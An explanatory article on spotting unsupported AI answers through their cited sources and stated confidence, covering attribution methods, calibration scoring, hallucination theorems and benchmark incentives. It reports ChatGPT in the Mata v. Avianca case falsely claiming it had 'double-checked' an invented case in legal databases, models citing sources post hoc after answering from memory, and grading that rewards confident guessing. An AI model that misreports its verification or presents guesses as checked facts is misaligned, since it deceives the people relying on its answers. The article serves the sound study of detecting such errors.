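# Detecting unsupported AI answers from their sources and self-reported confidence

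## What an unsupported answer is and how the two warning signs are measured

A language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing to choose each piece. Its answers are usually fluent, whether or not they are right. A *hallucination*, also called a *confabulation*, is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in any source. An *unsupported answer* is one for which the sources consulted give no adequate evidence, whether or not it is true. People who want to catch unsupported answers rely mostly on two warning signs. The first is that the answer cites no source, a source that does not exist, or a source that does not support it. The second is the model's confidence, especially the confidence stated in the text it generates.

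In one well-documented case, both signs were misleading. Early in 2023, a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked the chatbot ChatGPT for court decisions to support an injury claim that an airline wanted dismissed as too late. One result was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation was in the proper form for a US federal appeals court decision, and the text of the supposed decision named three real federal judges. The case does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 order that sanctioned the lawyers, Judge Castel traced the citation to a different decision and the docket number to yet another, and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. According to a transcript in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures and harms involving AI, ChatGPT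 replied that it was, and that on "double-checking" the case "does indeed exist" in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

ChatGPT expressed its certainty in words, but in newer tests models state theirs as a number. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter, and gave them the option of replying that no such article exists. That was the correct reply to some questions. For example, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach appears in the regulations that implement Saudi Arabia's law, not in the law itself. The models gave a false citation in six of nine responses to questions of this type. Across the whole test, their average stated confidence was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The latest models also invent references.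 *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counted 35.3% of responses as fabricated among five models that first appeared in 2026.

### Truth, support and provenance

A person who doubts an AI's answer can ask whether it is true, whether a source supports it, and whether that source led the model to give it. Much confusion in the literature comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

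A source *supports* a statement if it contains enough evidence for it. The most widely used definition comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under this definition, a passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". The paper's main example is a chatbot's remark that "he was 25 years old". The remark is unclear on its own, so the tester first uses the conversation to spell out that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though it isn't given.

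Whether a text supports a statement is therefore a judgement, which depends on how much readers may add from their own knowledge and assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues also pair the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) with the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader still has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the same edition.

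The test deliberately leaves out truth. It takes the source as given, so a supported statement can still be false, and the quality of the source needs a separate check. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as supported, although their instructions told them not to do this for answers they knew to be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. Menick and colleagues point to the quotation requirement as a cause. It makes the true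 answer about Red Bull hard to give, because hardly anyone writes a page denying that the drink makes people grow wings.

An answer can also be true but unsupported. Menick and colleagues mention the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher. It is true, but a short quotation can hardly establish it, since the evidence would be a list of every president's occupations. If a model made the statement and cited a biography of one president, its answer would be true, but the source would not support it.

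*Provenance* is the source that actually led the model to make a statement. A model can answer from documents supplied with the question or from memory, meaning what it learned in training. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, show the difference with the question of what the capital of Germany is. The model is given two documents. Document 1 reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 praises Berlin's night-life. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites document 2, the answer is true but the cited text does not support it. If it cites document 1, the text does support it. But almost any model can answer "Berlin" without reading anything, so it may have answered from memory and then cited the document that happened to match, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The answer and citation would be the same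 if the model had actually used document 1.

For this reason, Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. A document can also influence a statement without supporting it, by leading the model to an answer that the document does not contain.

How a model came to cite a supporting source probably matters little to a reader who wants to confirm one simple fact. A document that gives Berlin as the capital is evidence for that either way. Wallat and colleagues are thinking of law and medicine, where a cited document may be long and hard to judge, and where readers may trust the citation as an account of how the answer arose. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go further in *Cited but Unused*, arguing that a passage has no confirmatory power if it merely agrees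 with a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong for the Berlin case. But post-rationalisation does make a matching passage weaker evidence that the answer is probably right, because a system that looks for agreement after answering will often find some.

### Four ways to attribute an answer

*Source attribution* means linking a statement to the text that supports it or gave rise to it. These two kinds of link belong to different research traditions. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls an attribution corroborative when the source supports the statement, and contributive when a training source influenced the model to produce it. The paper describes both using the same four parts: a piece of the answer (say, "3,475 kilometers" as the diameter of the moon), a collection of candidate texts, a rule that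 scores each candidate against the piece, and a cutoff at or above which a candidate counts as a source. The score may depend on whether the exact words occur in the text, whether the text implies the statement, or whether the output would have changed without the text. In practice, researchers attribute answers in four main ways.

The simplest method is to take the references that the model supplies, which *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls direct model-driven attribution. When the model has no documents to work from, it generates the reference the same way it generates the answer, and it can invent either one. Testing such a reference means checking whether the cited work exists, whether its authors, title and date are right, and whether it supports the statement. Studies often leave out the later checks. For example, *Biomedical Reference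 Generation* checked whether references named a real paper and described it correctly, but not whether the paper supported the passage that cited it.

Another way is to check the answer against documents. In *retrieval*, a search program finds documents and gives them to the model, which answers with them in view. In other systems the model answers first, and the system then searches for evidence and may revise the answer. In both cases, someone or something must judge whether the documents support the answer. Rashkin and colleagues used trained people. Because people are slow and expensive, many later studies use an *entailment check*, an automatic judgement of whether a passage implies a statement. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes the main variants. AutoAIS automates the yes-or-no test of Rashkin and colleagues. AttrScore uses a language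 model to give each citation one of four labels: attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory or non-attributable. If a check shows only that a whole document supports an answer, the reader still has to find the supporting passage, so the same paper tests each sentence of the document separately.

Support checks of this kind don't show whether the model took its answer from the passages or from memory. Measures of influence are meant to show this by changing the input and observing how the output changes. Some methods delete a passage and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. One of them, ContextCite, deletes many random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each passage contributed. Abbas and colleagues change a fact instead. Suppose the retrieved text dates *Wonderwall Music* to 1968 and the model answers "1968". The experimenter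 replaces 1968 with 1990 throughout the passages and their titles, then asks again. The model relied on the passages if it now answers "1990" and on memory if it still answers "1968". If it gives both dates or neither, the case is undecided. Answers that this test traced to memory usually still carried a citation.

The remaining way is to search the training text. An answer from memory isn't based on a supplied document, but something in the training data may have led to it. A researcher can look for passages that contain the same words, or estimate how the output would differ if the model had never trained on a given document. These two methods can give different results. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for estimating influence sometimes pick out training documents whose content is unrelated to the answer, and a document that matches the answer perfectly may have contributed little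 to it. They suggest that an output could be counted as memorised if a training document both matches it exactly and strongly influenced it.

Looking up references and checking documents therefore test support. Altering the input tests an answer's provenance among the supplied documents, and searching the training text is a way to look for the provenance of an answer from memory. Whichever method is used, establishing that an answer is true also requires a reliable source.

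### Three kinds of confidence

*Self-reported confidence*, or verbalised confidence, is the certainty a model states in words or numbers. It is the only measure that every user can obtain, because it requires only an ordinary chat window. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and had each return an answer and a confidence together. In a separate request, they showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was true, a measure known as P(True). They then reworded that request, and in one version asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from one. Although the requests were logically equivalent and the answers stayed fixed, the scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9%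 of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 because of the change in wording. Stated confidence therefore depends on how it is requested, and two studies that ask differently have not measured quite the same thing.

*Token probability* comes from the model's internal calculations. Before writing each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Entropy, a related quantity, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and is calculated by summing −p log p over all of them. The entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on "Berlin", and one bit if it splits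 the probability evenly between "Berlin" and "Bonn".

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue for showing these numbers to whoever supervises a model. They reason that a model can be trained to write any expression of doubt or confidence, but under standard training it cannot change the entropy independently of whether its answers are correct. Most chat interfaces do not display these numbers. They are also hard to interpret, because a token probability applies to wording. A model that splits its probability between "Berlin" and "the city of Berlin" may look unsure even though both answers state the same fact.

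The third measure is agreement among repeated answers. The tester asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses its tokens, and counts how often the answers match. Meyer and colleagues drew three additional answers and scored the original by the share that agreed with it, so the only possible scores were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They decided whether answers matched by comparing normalised names, while a method called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning first. Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. In four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors in this test, all three additional answers repeated the error.

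### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Researchers need questions with known answers to judge any of these measures. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of three confidence levels for each.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
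|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 20 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 20 points |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 10 points |

The model gets 67 of the 100 right. It is overconfident at every level, which is typical of real models too. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the last column into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

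ECE = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.19

A perfectly calibrated model would have a gap of zero between its confidence and its accuracy. Models report many different confidence levels, so the tester must sort the answers into groups before measuring the gap, and the result depends on the grouping. For example, if a group contains 50 answers whose confidence is 20 points too high and 50 whose confidence is 20 points too low, the errors cancel and the group shows no gap.

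The *Brier score*, which doesn't require grouping the answers, is the average squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A correct answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum before averaging, a wrong one at 95% adds 0.9025, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25. The score for the 100 answers is about 0.246.

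Both scores measure whether the confidence numbers are right. Someone looking for errors also needs to know whether wrong answers have lower confidence than correct ones, which the *AUROC* measures. The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the positive cases are the 67 correct answers and the negative cases are the 33 wrong ones, which makes 67 × 33 = 2,211 possible pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 918 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 378, and the two are equal in 915. The AUROC is therefore (918 + 457.5) / 2,211, or about 0.62, which is only slightly better than guessing.

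An AUROC below 0.5 means that the measure ranks pairs of answers in the wrong order more often than the right one. Mason and Anand found AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36 for self-reported confidence in four families of models, on a set of questions that included some designed to invite made-up answers. Meyer and colleagues found 0.956 and 0.937 on ordinary trivia questions. An AUROC describes a model on a particular set of questions and can be very different on another.

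In practice, a reviewer has to pick a confidence threshold and flag the answers at or below it for checking. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that have the fault. If the reviewer flags only the ten answers at 50%, six are wrong, so the precision is 60%, but 27 of the 33 errors go unflagged. Flagging every answer at 80% or below catches 18 errors among 40 flagged answers, a precision of 45%. The other 15 errors are in answers at 95%, so catching them with a threshold would require flagging all 100 answers.

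Suppose another model gives the same 100 answers but states 67% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one group, whose confidence and accuracy are both 67%, so its ECE is 0, which means perfect calibration. But its confidence is useless for finding errors, because any threshold flags either all of the answers or none. Its AUROC is 0.5, since every pair is a tie. The Brier score doesn't reveal this problem either, since it is about 0.221, better than the 0.246 of the earlier model, whose confidence ranked its answers slightly better than chance.

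Poor calibration is also the easier of the two faults to repair. Given enough questions with known answers, a developer can relabel the first model's 95% as 75%, its 80% as 60% and its 50% as 40%. The ECE then drops to 0 and the Brier score to about 0.209, which is better than the constant model's. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because relabelling does not change the order of the answers. The repair holds only as long as new questions resemble the ones used to make it, and relabelling cannot produce a ranking if a model gives every answer the same confidence.

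Real models come close to both extremes. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When shown only the documents that held the answer, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers confidence scores between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, and got 82.9% right. Treating that range as one group gives an ECE of 0.156. Subtracting about 16 points from every score would remove the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but would not help separate the 21 wrong answers from the 102 correct ones. Fable 5's confidence scores varied more on the same questions. Flagging its answers with scores below 90 would flag 26 answers and catch 8 of its 13 errors. That is a precision of only 31%, but it is roughly three times the model's overall error rate.

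Meyer and colleagues' results for P(True) on DeepSeek Flash show the opposite pattern, good ranking with poor calibration. The AUROC was 0.920, but P(True) averaged 0.776 while 90.9% of the answers were correct, so the model was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.133. These figures are rough because the sample contained only nine errors, but relabelling would help this measure more than it would help GPT-5.6-sol.

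Mistakes in marking the answers, whether by a person or a program, affect all these scores. A correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues first used an automatic comparison with a list of accepted answers, which counted "Hazell" as wrong because the list had "James Hazell". Checking the apparent errors by hand, and dropping one disputed question, raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. Sánchez's automatic marking also rejected some correct answers over details such as date format, so the gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be smaller than it looks. The choice between marking for support and marking for truth matters just as much. GopherCite's "wings" would count as a success if marked for support but as an error if marked for truth, so this choice also affects whether high confidence in that answer looks justified.

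## What each sign can show in principle

So far, calibration has meant how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. In the best-known theorem about hallucination, it is instead a property of the text a model generates. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model which imitates its training text closely enough will generate some false statements even if everything in that text is true. They also showed how to estimate the rate of such statements from the training data.

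### Facts that appear once in training

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can work out what she ate from what other people ate, whereas someone who understands arithmetic can judge an inequality they have never seen.

Suppose the training data consist of a million true lunch reports, and half of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. If you remove one report at random, there is a 50% chance that none of the remaining reports mention its lunch. A new report from the same source is therefore about 50% likely to describe a lunch that is absent from the training data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

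A model that imitates the source must also produce new lunches about half the time. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and for every lunch that somebody ate there are a huge number that nobody did. Nearly all the new lunches it generates will be false, so about half of its output will be hallucinated. For n training documents, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

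hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007, and the term before it is negligible if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. In the lunch example, a perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate at least 49% of the time.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This last assumption matters most, and it fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit and correctly guess lunches it hasn't seen. Kalai and Vempala prove a version that allows some departures from this assumption, but they acknowledge that the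 messiness of real text might lower the minimum rate.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept the assumptions about unseen statements and the scarcity of facts but dropped calibration. They conclude that hallucination is unavoidable because the model generates statements absent from its training data. Such a model will hallucinate with high probability whether or not it is calibrated, and a larger training set does not prevent this as long as the model keeps generating such statements. A model that only repeats its training data avoids the problem, but it can't say anything new.

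Calibration here is a relation between two probability distributions, the model's and the source's. A model is calibrated if, for each group of statements it generates with the same probability, the source produces those statements with that probability on average. For example, suppose a model generates reports of 10,000 different lunches, each with a probability of one in a million, so that together they make up 1% of its output. The model is calibrated on this group if those lunches also make up 1% of the source's reports. But the source's 1% might consist of repeated reports of the same 50 real lunches, while the other 9,950 never happened. The model would then be calibrated on this group even though 99.5% of the statements in it are false.

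None of this concerns the confidence a model reports when someone asks how sure it is. The model could generate those lunches and then give each one a confidence of 0.5%, which would be excellent calibration in the sense of the previous section. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* presents hallucinations as a consequence of calibration, but defines calibration as accurate confidence in a statement. Under that definition, accurate self-reports would lead to false statements, which the theorem does not imply. Kalai and Vempala cite evidence that models contain usable signals of their own hallucinations, and consider it consistent with their result. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that self-reported confidence must fail as a warning sign.

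It also doesn't explain invented references. A published work usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, library indexes and other works' reference lists, so few references appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every reference. If so, fabricated citations like the one in *Mata v. Avianca* are avoidable, and looking references up in a database would help even if it contained nothing beyond the training text.

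### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It relates the errors a model generates to the errors it makes when used to classify statements. In the classification test, half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a statement is classed as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on this test, less two terms that are usually small. If the facts follow no pattern, errors are unavoidable in classification and therefore in generated text. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

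This applies to a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, partly to make it more truthful, and the second half of the paper is about why hallucinations survive that stage. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct earns 0.01 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy.

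Ranking models by accuracy can place one model above another even when it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2% of the questions.

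The remedy that the 2025 paper proposes is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can then expect to score

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p/(1 − p) is greater than L. If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the two options must be equally good at p = t, so the penalty has to be

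L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, L is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a misprint; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Even a one-point penalty for each wrong answer reverses the SimpleQA ranking. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini's score becomes 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 and o4-mini's becomes −56.2. Both are below the score of zero that a model would get by declining every question.

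Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues extend it by stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it declines to answer. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would have dropped the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the method there picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which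 means that they answered too often given the stated penalties.

### Objections to the grading argument

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else, though it would not be much use. Vempala, in a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI that is also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that further training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, but the model would leave some questions unanswered. Some researchers think that hallucination is inevitable however models are graded. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, restates an argument from the theory of computation that no computable model can match every possible body of truths, so there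 will always be questions that it fails to answer correctly. However, such a failure is a hallucination only if the model gives an answer.

Web search reduces hallucinations because models need to guess fewer answers. But searches sometimes find nothing useful, and guessing is then still the better strategy under right-or-wrong grading.

Kalai and colleagues raise a stronger objection to their own proposal, which is that people rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do, so a model that declines sensibly when the penalty is stated may still guess in ordinary use. They suggest that tests without a stated penalty could use scores suited to each context, but admit that it is difficult to assess how much harm different errors do. Their experiment shows that the new scoring would favour a developer who reduces hallucinations, but they did not train any model under it, so the idea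 that it would lead to more honest models is plausible but untested. Grading may not be the only cause of hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes them to reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, when these favour long and confident answers over accurate ones. Changing the benchmarks would not fix that directly, and experiments are needed to find out whether rewarding calibration in training works better.

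Evaluators have taken up part of the proposal. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could still score it below a fair answer containing factual errors. Since the 2025 paper, Anthropic has reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate next to accuracy. According to Live in the Future, a technology site, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on this benchmark in spring 2026, but when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. In November, Voss reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) that Google's model had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answered at least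 45% of the questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues expected additional measures like these to have little influence while the main benchmarks stayed the same. So far, there is little sign of mainstream benchmarks stating a penalty for wrong answers in their questions.

Reporting calibration error would not solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answers every question wrongly and gives each answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

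### When flagging pays

A person who decides whether to flag an AI's claim faces much the same choice as a model deciding whether to answer. Let a false alarm, meaning a flag on a supported claim, cost 1 unit, and let a miss, meaning an unsupported claim that gets through, cost c units. If the precision of the flags is P, then each flag avoids a cost of c with probability P and wastes 1 unit with probability 1 − P. The average gain per flag is

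Pc − (1 − P)

This is above zero when P(1 + c) is greater than 1, so flagging pays if

P > 1/(1 + c)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. A detector catches 70% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Supported | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

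Only 70 of the 250 flags are right, a precision of 28%. Flagging prevents 70 misses but raises 180 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 180/70, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm. This is easily true of a court filing, where a false alarm means a few minutes in a legal database and a miss can lead to sanctions, but it may not be true of a pub quiz. This calculation leaves out the effort of checking correct flags. If every flagged claim takes the same effort to check, a miss has to be more than 250/70, or about 3.6, times as bad as one check.

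Precision is low here mainly because unsupported claims are much rarer than supported ones, and a detector's precision falls as the fault it looks for gets rarer. Abbas and colleagues looked for claims that models had taken from memory instead of the supplied documents, and found rates from 1.2% to 15.7% depending on the model. For warnings from a detector with the accuracy in the example to be worth acting on, a miss would have to be about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm at the 15.7% rate, and about 24 times as bad at 1.2%. Abbas and colleagues concluded that their own detector was not accurate enough to act on at the rates they found. A second warning sign can help if it removes more false alarms than real faults.

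The formula also connects flagging to the penalty rule. If a miss is as bad as three false alarms, a reviewer should flag any claim with more than a 25% chance of being unsupported and pass the rest, which are at least 75% likely to be supported. A penalty of 3 for wrong answers gives the same 75% threshold.

A set of flags can pass this test overall and still include flags that aren't worth raising. In the previous section's example of 100 answers, six of the ten answers at 50% confidence were wrong, as were 12 of the 30 at 80%. Suppose a miss is 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the break-even precision about 43%. Flagging both groups has a precision of 45% and a net benefit equivalent to avoiding 1.4 false alarms. Flagging only the first group raises the net benefit to 3.8, because the second group has a precision of 40% and reduces the benefit by 2.4. A reviewer choosing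 a threshold should therefore apply the formula to each additional group of answers.

### When missing support is evidence of error

These calculations treat lack of support as the fault to detect. But readers often want to know whether the claim is false, and a failed search is evidence of that only to the extent that the search would have found support if it existed.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false. A thorough search finds support for 95% of the true claims and, through misleading or mistaken sources, for 5% of the false ones. It finds no support for 45 true claims and 95 false ones, so a claim without support has a 68% chance of being false. A poor search that finds support for only 30% of the true claims, and still for 5% of the false ones, leaves 630 true claims and 95 false ones without support. A claim without support then has a 13% chance of being false, barely above the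 10% before the search. In general, if a search finds support for a share s of true claims and a share f of false ones, finding no support multiplies the odds that a claim is false by (1 − f)/(1 − s), which leaves the odds unchanged when s and f are equal.

For s to be high, the supporting text must exist, the collection must contain it, the search must find it and the checker must recognise it. These conditions are easy to meet for a published court decision, because its citation gives a volume and page where anyone can look. The absence of *Varghese* from the cited page was therefore close to proof that the case was invented.

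Meyer and colleagues got less clear-cut results with biographies. They had a model check 100 claims about people against the first 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article. Twelve claims ended up with too little evidence either way, but this is only weak evidence of whether they were true, since the relevant information could have been later in the article or in another source. Even apparent contradictions were unreliable, as a manual check overturned 15 of the 20 claims the model had marked as contradicted.

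Judging an answer without searching can be worse. In *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, Churchill (2026) describes how his firm's AI news filter picked up an Anthropic announcement about a standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment. The firm dismissed it as a probable hallucination because it seemed out of character for the company and included an odd detail about a quantum computer's laser. Opening one web page showed it was real. The announcement was two days old, so a model trained before then would have had no record of it, whether or not it was true.

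How much a missing source matters therefore depends on the kind of fact. A birthday may be recorded only in one obituary. Kalai and Vempala expect a model to get such facts wrong, but a search could easily miss the obituary even when the model's answer is correct. A journal article leaves traces in many places, so if a careful search finds none, the model has probably invented it.

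## Experiments that ask a model to name its sources from memory

A model without search generates a reference as it does any other text, so the reference may not match a real work. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found that many invented titles were mixtures of real ones. For example, GPT-4 produced "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". No such paper exists, but one about grid computing has nearly the same title, and another is called "Access Control in Cloud Computing".

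Models sometimes name a real work but get its authors, year or page numbers wrong, or get every detail right for a work that does not support the claim. A reader can use a library catalogue to find invented works and wrong details, but not to check whether a work supports the claim.

In June 2025, Linardon had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews about mental disorders, then looked up all 176 references (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). Of these, 35 did not exist, 64 were real works with at least one wrong detail, and 77 were entirely correct. The invented and inaccurate references made up 56% of the total, somewhat less than the "nearly two-thirds" in the paper's abstract. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, for 33 of the invented works, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles,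 so a working link does not prove that the cited work exists.

Linardon chose disorders that have been studied to different degrees. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on depression, 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three. Narrowing the topic to digital treatments had no consistent effect. The share of invented references rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o wrote only one review per prompt, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Linardon also doesn't state whether web search was off. Still, it makes sense that a model would invent fewer references on well-studied topics, because it has more chances to learn a reference that appears often in its training text.

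### Asking a model who wrote the paper

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could detect its own invented references without outside help. They picked 200 computer science topics at random and asked six models for five titles on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if the Bing search engine found it as a quoted phrase, and as invented if not. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. The rates for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 were between 66.2% and 76.7%.

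The researchers then asked each model *direct questions* about whether its own titles existed. They tried three wordings, asked each one ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the score. The plainest wording asked only whether the reference existed. The other two also mentioned that a language model had produced it, and one of these listed other references for comparison.

An *indirect question* asks who wrote the work. The researchers asked it three times in separate sessions, so that the model could not see its earlier replies. They had the same model rate how far the lists of authors overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and took the average as the score. In their example, the model replies each time that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists. But it names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.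 The lists share no names, which suggests that the title is invented. The idea comes from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions.

For ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, asking about authors separated real titles from invented ones better than any direct question did. For GPT-4, the two approaches did about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.878 for the question about authors and 0.887 for the plainest direct question. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best results for every model, but no method worked well on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

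Agrawal and colleagues list the scores of 60 of ChatGPT's titles, 30 real and 30 invented. The author lists had no overlap for 23 of the invented titles. They also had no overlap for 8 of the real ones, probably because the model had learned those titles but not who wrote them. If these small samples are typical, flagging every title with no overlap would miss nearly a quarter of the invented titles, and at ChatGPT's rate of invention, about 81% of the flagged titles would be invented.

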